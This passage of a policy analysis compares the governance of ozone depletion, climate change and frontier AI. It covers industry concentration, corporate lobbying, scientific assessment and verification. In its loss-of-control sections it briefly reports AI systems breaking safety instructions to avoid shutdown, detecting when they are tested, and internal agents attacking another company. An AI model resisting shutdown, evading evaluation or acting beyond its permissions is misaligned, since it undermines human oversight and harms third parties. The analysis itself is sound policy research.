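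In 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, calculated that CFC production was growing fast enough to cause significant ozone loss under almost every scenario they tried. Senior managers accepted their advice that production should stay at its existing level. On 16 September, the Alliance publicly supported a global limit on the growth of production capacity. DuPont had waited for this announcement before revealing its own change of policy.

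This support had limits. The EPA wanted to phase out CFCs within ten years, while DuPont wanted twenty or thirty. The company backed the 50 per cent cut in the Montreal Protocol but still held that the science did not justify an immediate reduction. On 4 March 1988 its chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to US senators that the evidence did not show a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". *Du Pont*, a critical case study of the company, quotes the letter. On 15 March an international panel of scientists reported that ozone was already thinning over the northern hemisphere. Less than a week later, DuPont's managers decided to stop making CFCs altogether.

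### Why DuPont changed its mind

Maxwell and Briscoe give most weight to profit. CFCs had become a cheap bulk product with thin margins, but companies expected to sell the substitutes for five to ten times as much. Suppose a firm sells 100 tonnes of CFCs at $1,000 a tonne and keeps 5 per cent as profit, or $5,000. If it sells only 40 tonnes of a substitute at $7,000 a tonne and keeps 15 per cent, it makes $42,000. The margins are invented, but the 40 tonnes matches DuPont's plan to meet up to 40 per cent of future CFC demand with HCFCs.

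No customer would choose to pay seven times as much for a substitute, so the firm needs a rule that takes the cheaper product off the market. Customers have little reason to fight such a rule if the chemical is a small part of their product's cost. If a $500 refrigerator contains $2 worth of CFCs, a sevenfold price adds $12. Few new competitors would enter the market, because making the substitutes required difficult chemistry and a plant that cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

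Parson, the historian of the ozone regime, doubts that DuPont accepted the protocol in order to raise its profits. Gareau (2010), in *A critical review of the successful CFC phase-out*, reports this view but finds the profit motive hard to dismiss. In 1986 DuPont could have hoped for a large profit but could not have counted on one, because the new markets were risky. Electronics companies used CFC-113, the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs, to clean circuit boards. Rather than wait for a replacement, they switched to water-based solutions or redesigned the process so that the boards needed no cleaning. World consumption of CFC-113 fell from 276,700 tonnes in 1988 to 126,500 in 1992. Congress also taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and restricted HCFCs.

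Fear of American rules explains why DuPont wanted an international limit, which profit alone does not explain. Under a court settlement, the EPA had to propose a decision on further domestic controls by May 1987 and make a final one by November. Bills before Congress would have cut CFCs by up to 95 per cent. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, wrote in his 1987 briefing that unilateral controls would be the worst outcome for American industry. DuPont had already seen its foreign competitors gain from one such control. DeSombre likewise finds that US companies preferred uniform international rules to the stricter domestic ones they expected.

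Fear of liability is a more speculative motive. A company that kept selling a product after its own scientists had linked it to skin cancer would have been an attractive target for lawsuits. But Maxwell and Briscoe, who had help from DuPont officials, do not list liability among the company's reasons. The officials denied that expiring patents had played a part.

DuPont said it followed the science. This explanation is most convincing for March 1988, because neither the company's costs nor its competitors can have changed much in the twenty days between Heckert's letter and the public announcement. It is less convincing as a full explanation, because other producers read the same findings and did not act as quickly. Falkner adds that the panel's report did not call for any particular policy. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had in effect chosen substitutes in 1986 and that the report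 only brought the date forward.

DuPont's motives probably mattered at different times. The threat of domestic rules best explains why it asked for an international limit in 1986, and the new findings explain the timing of the phase-out. The prospect of selling substitutes made both decisions much easier. Winning similar support from firms for another regime may therefore require a credible threat of regulation as well as a profitable alternative.

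### European producers and their governments

European companies suspected that DuPont had made a secret breakthrough in substitutes. They reluctantly accepted a limit on production, but only one that left room for growth. Atochem opposed the treaty until the end of the negotiations.

The firms' governments mostly sided with them. Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told the US Senate that the European Community had based its position largely on data and arguments from ICI, Atochem and the German company Hoechst. Company executives often sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. ICI was Britain's largest industrial firm.

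The United States also tried to protect its own industry from competitors in countries that might not ratify the treaty. Days before the signing, it asked for a rule that the treaty would take effect only after every producing country had approved it (Los Angeles Times, 1987). This rule would have let any one producing country block the treaty.

Hoechst changed sides next. CFCs brought in about DM 200 million a year, only 0.5 per cent of its turnover, and it was already moving from bulk chemicals to more profitable ones. In December 1988, after a German parliamentary commission had called for a 95 per cent cut, the company accepted an eventual phase-out. A few months later it set itself a deadline of 1995 and urged the German government to seek similar cuts across Europe, so that its competitors would face the same limits. Germany then pushed the Community towards a faster phase-out against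 resistance from Britain and France.

Government positions continued to follow company strategies in the 1990s. DuPont had invested in both HCFCs and HFCs, while ICI had moved more decisively into HFCs. Falkner links this difference to a near reversal of roles, with most European governments wanting early limits on HCFCs and the United States resisting them.

Chemical producers did not always decide which substitute replaced CFCs. In 1992 Greenpeace persuaded a nearly bankrupt East German manufacturer to build refrigerators cooled by hydrocarbons, which need neither CFCs nor HFCs. By 1996 such models had 90 per cent of the German household market, which seriously set back Hoechst's plans for HFCs. They failed in North America, where safety rules kept them out and manufacturers had already chosen HFCs. Producers got the substitute they wanted to sell where they worked closely with their customers,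 as in American refrigeration.

### Fossil fuels

Methyl bromide, a soil fumigant, was also made by a few companies, including Great Lakes Chemical in the United States and Dead Sea Bromine in Israel, but they had no profitable replacement to sell. The main American users were concentrated too, with growers of Florida tomatoes and California strawberries accounting for about half of US consumption. Gareau reports that the United States, under pressure from its growers, threatened to leave the treaty in 2003. So concentration helps little when the firms and their customers only stand to lose.

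Fossil fuels have the same problem on a much larger scale. The CFC business was worth about $1 billion a year. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels of oil a day, which at $60 a barrel comes to $6 billion daily, not counting coal and gas. The industry is also less concentrated. The Carbon Majors database traces half of the world's fossil carbon dioxide emissions in 2023 to the products of 36 companies, and the other half to those of many more. Several of the largest, such as Saudi Aramco and Coal India, are mostly state-owned. Atochem had to persuade the French government to defend its interests, whereas the Saudi government already shares most of Aramco's interests.

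Much of the fossil fuel industry's wealth is still underground. Christophe McGlade and Paul Ekins calculated in 2015 that keeping warming below 2°C would mean leaving about a third of oil reserves, half of gas reserves and over 80 per cent of coal reserves unused until 2050. A coal company that gives up coal may have no business left, whereas Hoechst could give up CFCs and lose only 0.5 per cent of its turnover.

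The firms that profit from climate policy, above all the makers of solar panels, batteries and electric cars, are mostly not the firms that sell fossil fuels. By contrast, CFC producers were well placed to sell the substitutes, so regulation could turn them from opponents into supporters. Climate policy creates new supporters, but its opponents stay in business. Maxwell and Briscoe wrote in 1997 that the costs of averting climate change would be concentrated and the benefits widely dispersed. Oye and Maxwell call such cases Olsonian. Compensating the fossil fuel industry would be extremely expensive because of its size.

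### AI developers

The frontier AI industry is about as concentrated as the CFC industry was. The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated in December 2025 that Anthropic had 40 per cent of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27 per cent and Google 21 per cent. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 40² + 27² + 21² = 2,770. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, and its estimate excludes consumer spending and covers little of the Chinese market, but few people would dispute that these three companies lead.

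Revenue overstates how much the three leading companies control, because the Chinese companies that give their models away account for a larger share of use, and of the danger, than of sales. If the three accepted a limit and the Chinese companies did not, customers could switch to the Chinese models.

OpenAI and Anthropic are also more like a coal company than like Hoechst, because frontier models are nearly their whole business. Google is closer to the chemical companies because it earns most of its money from advertising and could survive a limit on new models, though it would give up a market it badly wants.

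### The chip supply chain

Chip supply is even more concentrated. An AI chip passes through several stages before it reaches a data centre, and one to three firms dominate each stage.

| Stage | Leading firms | Where they are based |
|---|---|---|
| Design of AI chips | Nvidia, followed by Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei | United States, China |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC, followed by Samsung and Intel | Taiwan, South Korea, United States |
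| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | Netherlands |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron | South Korea, United States |

Lithography machines print circuits onto silicon, and ASML is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet type needed for the most advanced chips. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index for that market is therefore 10,000, the highest possible. TSMC had about 70 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in mid-2025, so the index for that market is at least 4,900, and TSMC's share of the best AI chips is higher. High-bandwidth memory sits beside the processor and supplies data fast enough to keep it from sitting idle.

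An international body could track what these few firms ship and so learn a great deal about who can train a frontier model. So far the United States has used its position in the supply chain mainly for its own advantage. Since October 2022 it has restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the Netherlands and Japan have added their own controls.

This has given China a strong reason to build a separate supply chain. Huawei already designs AI chips, and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC makes them with older lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, which had not yet produced working chips. If China succeeds, every stage will have at least two suppliers in rival countries, and it will no longer be possible to monitor the industry through a handful of allied firms.

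Chip firms have an interest in avoiding limits, since they earn more when developers train larger models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure in May 2025. That December President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds. Taking a share of Nvidia's sales would give the government another reason not to restrict them.

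### What AI firms have asked for

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. Google also wanted federal law to override state AI laws. Congress considered a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate removed it in July by 99 votes to 1.

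Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill that became law in September 2025. The law requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but it does not limit what they can build. OpenAI had asked California to treat companies that followed certain federal or European rules as compliant with the state's own rules.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code of practice that helps companies comply with the EU's AI Act, while Meta refused. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Mistral also joined dozens of European companies, including ASML, in asking for a two-year pause in parts of the act. Mistral, a French national champion, had lobbied against binding rules for general-purpose models before France, with Germany and Italy, resisted them in 2023.

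The disagreement has moved into elections. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports stronger safeguards.

This split in the industry resembles the one DuPont opened in 1986, but the rules in dispute are much milder. DuPont supported a global limit on production of its own product, while none of these requests would cap the capability of the companies' models.

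### Which firms would gain from binding limits

A permanent cap on capability would probably hurt the leading developers most. Customers pay them more because their models are some months ahead, and under a cap the followers would catch up and compete on price. The cap would not push prices up by creating scarcity, as limits on CFC production did, because a developer can serve more customers with the same model. But the leaders would save on training costs. If two companies each spend $20 billion a year only to keep level with each other, a cap that stopped the race would save them both money. It is hard to tell from outside whether these savings would outweigh the loss of their lead.

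A rule requiring developers to prove that their models stay under control would create a better opportunity, but only for a developer that could prove this, and none can yet. DuPont's chemists, by contrast, had identified promising compounds before the company changed its position.

Some companies could already benefit from rules against misuse. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly keep their models' weights private, so a requirement to screen customers and block dangerous requests would cost them little, while the publisher of an open-weight model could hardly meet it. Within the United States, this comes close to a Stiglerian situation, but the likely losers include Chinese companies and Mistral, whose governments would have to agree to an international regime.

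Chipmakers could profit from a treaty that required new hardware. If governments accepted only chips that can report how they are used, data centres would have to replace many of their chips, and Nvidia would be the obvious seller. But Nvidia has so far opposed building controls into chips. In August 2025 it publicly rejected proposals for kill switches and backdoors, arguing that they would make chips less secure. It might also lose foreign customers to Huawei if they thought Washington could switch off their computers.

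A favourable score here requires both a concentrated industry and important firms that would gain from the rules.

| Problem | Concentration | Firms that could gain | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Fewer than six major producers | The largest producers, through substitutes | Favourable |
| Climate | Dozens of large producers, many state-owned | Clean technology firms, but few fossil fuel firms | Unfavourable |
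| AI: loss of control | Three leading developers, very few chip suppliers | Any developer that can prove control | Mixed |
| AI: misuse | High before a release of weights, low afterwards | Developers that sell supervised access | Mixed |
| AI: rivalry | High, especially in chips | Almost none | Unfavourable |

Rivalry scores worst even though its supply chain is the most concentrated. Both governments see their AI and chip companies as sources of national power, and a mutual limit would reduce those companies' sales without giving them anything new to sell.

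### Are supporters trying to shut out rivals?

Critics often treat a firm's support for regulation as proof of a hidden motive. The Cato Institute's *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* describes DuPont as encouraging rules that raised its rivals' costs. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, accused Anthropic of pursuing "regulatory capture" by spreading fear.

The charge against DuPont is partly right. Gareau notes that the three smallest American producers had all been sold by 1989, and Maxwell and Briscoe say the main losers were small producers, especially in developing countries. Governments could have done more for these producers. Developing countries wanted guaranteed access to the new technology, but the industrialised countries refused to make licensing compulsory. However, the rules also ended DuPont's own CFC business, and they would have protected the ozone layer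 just as well even if DuPont's motives had been entirely selfish.

Regulation can favour large firms even if nobody intends it to, because many of its costs are fixed. A safety audit that costs $20 million is 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company that earns $50 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $100 million. SB 53 avoids most of this effect by applying its heaviest duties only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Anthropic, which supported the law, is one of them, so it takes on compliance costs that its smallest competitors avoid.

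Other requests fit the charge better. Anthropic has pressed for tighter controls on chip exports, which burden its Chinese competitors and Nvidia. In a March 2025 submission, OpenAI called DeepSeek "state-controlled" and suggested that the United States and its allies restrict models produced in China. There may be good security reasons for both policies, but a Chinese company could not avoid either by making its models safer.

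Whether competing firms could comply with a rule is more useful to consider than the motives behind it. A flat ban on publishing the weights of powerful models would suit OpenAI and Anthropic but leave Moonshot or Mistral unable to continue their present business. A rule that allowed publication only after a model passed a test of how much it helps attackers would still reduce misuse, and Moonshot, which has already filtered its training data, could try to pass that test.

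## Knowledge of the harm and visibility of compliance

A rule that developers must test how much a model helps attackers is useful only if the test is reliable and other governments can find out whether developers ran it honestly. Most agreements face both difficulties, because governments may not know how serious the harm is or what the other parties are doing.

### How each kind of uncertainty blocks agreement

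Suppose a group of countries could spend $30 billion on a cut that would prevent $100 billion of damage if a new scientific theory is correct. A government that gives the theory a 50 per cent chance expects the group to gain $20 billion. A government that gives it a 20 per cent chance expects the group to lose $10 billion and will refuse, even though both governments want the same thing.

Doubt also gives governments a reason to wait. Suppose scientists will settle the question in five years, and a cut made then would still prevent $80 billion of damage. The first government expects to gain $25 billion by waiting, because it will spend nothing if the theory is wrong. If the late cut would prevent only $60 billion of damage, it expects to gain only $15 billion by waiting and should act now. Waiting is therefore most dangerous when the harm accumulates or is irreversible.

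Uncertainty about other parties' conduct makes their promises less reliable. In the pollution game, the threat to end cooperation deters any country that values next year's payoff at least half as much as this year's, but only if the others notice the cheating within a year. If they take three years, a cheating country collects 2 a year instead of 1 during that time, and the threat deters only countries that value next year's payoff at least 79 per cent as much as this year's. If they take five years, the threshold is 87 per cent.

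Governments usually deal with doubt about the harm through joint assessment by scientists from many countries, so that no side relies only on its own experts. Young thinks people often overlook how regimes add to shared knowledge in this way. Governments deal with doubt about conduct by exchanging data, admitting inspectors or measuring the pollutant themselves. Young adds that regimes don't always need to punish those who break the rules. States also comply because they helped to write the rules or consider them fair, and helping a state that has fallen behind can work better than threatening it.

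### Ozone science and ozone diplomacy

| Year | Science | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | James Lovelock measures CFCs in the lower atmosphere | – |
| 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland propose that CFCs destroy ozone | – |
| 1978 | – | The United States bans most CFC propellants |
| 1985 | British scientists report the Antarctic hole in May | Governments adopt the Vienna Convention in March |
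| 1987 | Research flights link the hole to chlorine | Governments sign the Montreal Protocol two weeks before the first results |
| 1988 | An international panel reports ozone loss beyond Antarctica | – |
| 1990 | – | The parties agree to phase out CFCs completely |

Many accounts credit science for the treaty. Benedick and Tolba, who both took part in the negotiations, stressed that scientists had spoken with one voice, which made it easier to sideline sceptics. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, rejects this explanation and argues that the treaty came before scientists agreed on what was happening. He considers the explanation an example of the "linear model", the belief that scientific knowledge naturally leads to political action.

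The dates mostly support him. Molina and Rowland's hypothesis rested on chemistry, and nobody had yet observed the ozone loss it predicted. The US National Academy of Sciences then estimated the eventual loss at about 16 per cent in 1979, 5 to 9 per cent in 1982 and 2 to 4 per cent in 1984, so the problem appeared to be shrinking shortly before the treaty talks.

No model had predicted the ozone hole. Ozone over a British research station in Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in spring. Some scientists blamed chlorine, while others suspected unusual winds or solar activity. The negotiators largely left the hole out of their discussions because scientists could not yet explain it. Grundmann thinks it still mattered because it made a slow and abstract threat seem urgent to policymakers. Both may be true, since the hole could have made people more worried without becoming part of the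 formal argument.

Grundmann also says that the 1988 panel agreed that ozone was declining worldwide but did not agree on the causes. This is fair for the global decline, but the panel did attribute the Antarctic hole mainly to chlorine from human activity.

Grundmann's own explanation relies on Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber's 1973 distinction between tame and wicked problems. A tame problem, such as an equation, has a clear solution, and people can tell when they have found it. A wicked problem, such as crime, has no agreed test of success, and people can only manage it. Grundmann considers ozone depletion tame. Governments could either wait or regulate the chemicals, and they would succeed if chlorine in the atmosphere returned to its earlier level. Once they chose to regulate, engineers could show them how.

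Grundmann's argument holds better for the signing of the treaty than for what followed. The parties agreed to a complete phase-out only after scientists had explained the ozone hole and found ozone losses elsewhere. Nine days after the 1988 report, DuPont announced it would leave the CFC business. Governments did not need a scientific consensus to sign the treaty, but having one probably helped them strengthen it.

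### Climate science and climate diplomacy

Climate scientists had much more evidence when climate negotiations began. They had measured carbon dioxide in the atmosphere continuously since 1958, and temperature records went back about a century further. In 1988 governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) to assess the research. The IPCC called human influence on warming unequivocal in 2021, but fossil fuel emissions were higher in 2024 than in 2021.

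In 2018 Grundmann pointed to an important gap in this knowledge. Scientists still disagreed about climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's likely range was then 1.5 to 4.5°C, and in 2021 it narrowed the range to 2.5 to 4°C. If this uncertainty had been the main obstacle to cutting emissions, governments should have become noticeably more willing to cut them after that.

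Grundmann's explanation is that climate change is a wicked problem. Governments could define success by temperature, carbon dioxide concentration or total emissions, and hardly anyone proposes returning to pre-industrial concentrations. They also disagree about the remedies. He lists 12 options, from nuclear power and carbon taxes to vegetarian diets and abolishing capitalism, and scientists cannot settle which a society should choose. He suggests dividing the problem into tamer ones, such as emissions from steel or cement, where people can agree on what progress means.

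The first cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals did not require scientific consensus, and consensus on climate change has not been enough to produce adequate emissions cuts. But two cases cannot show how much scientific uncertainty matters on average.

### Who assesses the evidence on AI

AI now has two international assessments. Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report at a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, in Britain. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026). Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, and the report lists China among those countries but not the United States.

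The second assessment comes from the UN's 40-member scientific panel, which, according to SpaceDaily, is meant to do for AI what the IPCC does for climate. The General Assembly approved its members by 117 votes to 2, with China in favour and the United States and Paraguay against (Euronews, *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm*, 2026). The panel published its first findings in July in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026) and plans a comprehensive report for 2027 (United Nations press release, 2026).

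Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the Safety Report several times. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between independent groups. Both avoid recommending specific policies.

At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said, "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News (2026)). This comes close to the linear model that Grundmann criticises, but the panel is more cautious. It describes an "evidence dilemma", a phrase the Safety Report also uses. Governments that act early may adopt rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, they may be too late. In the $30 billion example, this is the choice between cutting now and waiting five years, except that nobody knows how much damage a late cut would still prevent.

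### Evidence on misuse

The best measured evidence on biological misuse comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. One group could search the internet, and the other could also use leading AI models without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

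The AI group did lead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. In that group, 69 per cent of members grew cells successfully, compared with 55 per cent of the others, though chance could explain that difference. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6.

These results are somewhat reassuring about the AI models of mid-2025. But so few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate effect. The models also often recommended the wrong DNA sequences, a weakness that newer models may not share. And the results do not apply to trained biologists, who would need less help with practical skills.

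The assessments are similarly uncertain. The Safety Report finds substantial uncertainty about how much AI increases the real-world risk, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. The United Nations panel lists the question among its evidence gaps. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons.

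The evidence on cyberattacks is stronger because they are already happening. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the methods were not new, and the agency thought good security practice would have stopped nearly all of the attacks it had seen (CyberScoop, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, November 2026).

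The same abilities help defenders. The UN panel reports that developers of the Firefox browser fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026 with the help of advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. A count of attacks therefore does not show AI's net effect on security, which also depends on how many attacks AI prevents.

### Evidence on loss of control

Experts disagree much more about loss of control. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power was 5 per cent. More than a third of respondents put it at 10 per cent or higher. Yann LeCun, one of the field's pioneers, has long dismissed such fears. The Center for AI Safety reports in *AISN #81* (September 2026) that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the risk of extinction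 above 10 per cent within a decade but considers current models low-risk.

This range alone is wide enough to prevent agreement. In the earlier example, restraint that cost $500 billion was worthwhile if it lowered the probability of a $50 trillion disaster by one percentage point. Someone who puts the total risk at 10 per cent could easily accept that trade, but someone who puts it at 0.1 per cent could not, because they would expect restraint to lower the probability by at most 0.1 percentage points.

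In February 2026 the Safety Report concluded that AI systems could not yet escape human control in a lasting way but were improving at relevant skills, such as working alone. It also found that models had become more likely to detect when they were being tested, so tests before release could miss dangerous abilities. In July the UN panel wrote that nobody can guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations is growing. In laboratory tests, some systems have broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

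Similar failures have occurred outside laboratories. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running internally attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI in November, citing 80 loss-of-control incidents, including this attack (Linford, 2026, *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*).

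The incidents show that developers sometimes fail to contain their agents, but they don't settle the experts' disagreement over whether people could stop a more capable system. Sceptics can reasonably expect companies to fix these faults as they fix other software. Others worry that a company can't confirm a fix if the model behaves well only when it detects a test. By the standard of the ozone case, scientists have a plausible mechanism and some early observations, but no measurement that both sides accept.

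### An equivalent of the ozone level

The amount of ozone over a place is a single number that anyone with the right instrument can measure. Measuring it doesn't change it, and it falls as the harm grows. Nothing measured so far in AI has all of these properties.

Capability indices are the closest thing to a single number. The research group Epoch AI combines about 40 tests into one score. Another group, METR, measures the length of the tasks an AI agent can complete, based on the time a human expert would need. The UN panel reports that this length has been doubling every four to seven months. But these indices are more like measurements of CFCs than of ozone, because they track a possible cause of harm rather than the harm itself. A more capable model may or may not be harder to control.

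Incident databases, such as those of the OECD and MIT, track the harm itself. Their totals also rise when more people use AI or journalists pay more attention to it, and they can miss incidents that developers don't disclose.

For misuse, researchers could repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues with each new generation of models. The group without AI provides a counterfactual, which incident counts lack. The drawback is delay, because Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 but did not publish it until the following February.

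The best measure of loss of control may be the share of real tasks in which agents exceed their permissions. Outside auditors could estimate it from a random sample of developers' records, and it would not rise merely because people used agents more. It would still be a poor guide to rare disasters, since a model could behave well in a million small tasks and fail in one that mattered. Researchers are still working out how to assess such risks, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AI Safety Institute, 2026) lists this work among its priorities.

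### What outsiders can observe

Governments can monitor CFCs unusually well. Few factories make them, the parties report their production and trade every year, and CFCs have no natural source, so an unexplained rise in the atmosphere means someone is releasing them. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Other scientists traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese authorities took action, and emissions fell again.

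Carbon dioxide is harder to trace because plants and oceans also release and absorb it. But most of a country's emissions can be calculated from how much coal, oil and gas it burns, which governments already record for tax and trade. Emissions from deforestation and methane leaks are less certain, though satellites can increasingly detect both. It is already clear that emissions are too high, so poor visibility is not what is holding the climate regime back.

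An AI developer releases no gas that a distant instrument could detect. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison object that AI is digital and hard to detect, so several of the works focus on chips, which are physical objects that governments could control much as they control nuclear weapons material.

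Data centres are the easiest part of AI development to observe. The largest use as much electricity as a city and are visible in satellite images. Researchers have identified enough of them to estimate that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known clusters, and China 15 per cent. But they can count only the clusters they know about, and they can't tell from a photograph of a building whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one.

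Outsiders can barely observe training runs. *Anthropic slows its next AI as calls to pace AI converge* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic has postponed the start of its next training run until January 2027 and asked Congress to consider a wait of 60 to 90 days before much more capable models help to improve future ones. Outsiders know about the postponement because Anthropic announced it. If a competitor also promised to wait, outsiders would have no reliable way to check. EU law requires developers to notify the European Commission when a model's training compute passes 10^25 floating-point operations, but developers calculate that figure themselves.

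Anyone can test a model that is on sale, but outsiders cannot see how other people use it. They also cannot test models that a developer keeps for itself, such as the agents behind the July attack. Even government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share, according to the UN panel.

The US government has more access than most governments. It had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that officials could assess the model's capabilities, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The paper also reports that the White House has decided not to publish its framework for such evaluations. Other governments therefore cannot tell what standard an American model has met.

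Closer monitoring could also expose secrets. Hatz describes research by Jeffrey Ding on nuclear safety cooperation, which found that countries need a great deal of trust to share complex technology because each side risks revealing sensitive information. Similarly, an inspector who could confirm what a data centre was training might also learn how the developer was training it. Governments can spy on each other instead, as the Soviet Union did on the Manhattan Project, but a government that accuses another of cheating may have to reveal its sources to be believed. In some models of technology races, knowing more about a rival's progress increases the danger.

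### Scores for knowledge and visibility

| Problem | Knowledge of the harm | Visibility of compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Mixed in 1987, favourable soon afterwards | Favourable |
| Climate | Favourable | Favourable for fossil fuels, mixed for other sources |
| AI: loss of control | Unfavourable | Mixed |
| AI: misuse | Mixed | Mixed before a release of weights, unfavourable afterwards |
| AI: rivalry | Unfavourable | Unfavourable |

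Loss of control has a mixed score for visibility because frontier training still needs large data centres, which governments can find even if they cannot see what happens inside. The score would improve if chips could report how developers used them without revealing trade secrets. It would get worse if better algorithms let developers train dangerous models in small, ordinary facilities.

A ban on publishing model weights would be fairly easy to monitor, because a company cannot hide a public release. It is much harder to check whether a developer screens its customers properly. After a release, governments may notice attacks that use the model, but not the people preparing them on their own computers.

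Military rivalry over AI scores badly on knowledge of the harm, partly because governments have kept the subject out of joint assessment. The General Assembly limited the UN panel to non-military matters, so the panel cannot examine how military competition in AI might lead to war. Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that a broad agreement is likely until the major powers share an idea of what a stable balance in AI would be. The United States and the Soviet Union had reached some understanding of this kind about nuclear weapons before they agreed to limit the weapons' spread.

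## Whether frontier AI is a malign problem

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that more than 20 countries, including the United States and China, acknowledged at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit that advanced AI could cause harm through misuse or loss of control. Three years later, *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping both rebuffed calls to slow its development. Governments that share a fear of AI can still have conflicting interests, and how far those interests conflict depends on Underdal's incongruity, asymmetry and cumulative cleavages, and on how likely the governments think a catastrophe is.

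### Why AI looks strongly malign

Ozone depletion was an unwanted side effect of products such as refrigerators, whereas governments want powerful AI itself because they expect it to bring faster growth, better weapons and better intelligence. A state that holds back gives up these gains, while much of the resulting safety goes to other countries. The climate problem has the same incongruity, but holding back on AI also means giving up military advantages.

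The US government showed how much it values unrestricted use in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic. The company wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use its model Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). A federal appeals court upheld the designation in September by two votes to one. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). A month before that decision, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

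Officials may have objected mainly to a supplier deciding what the armed forces can do, so the dispute does not prove that the Pentagon wants fully autonomous weapons. But a government that will not let its own companies limit its use of AI is unlikely to welcome foreign inspectors.

A leader also has less reason to stop than a follower. In September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

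The follower has its own reason to refuse a freeze, because a freeze would make its inferiority permanent. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, an American proposal after the Second World War to put nuclear technology under international control. One study reviewed by Hatz concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to cement US dominance. China could see a cap on AI the same way.

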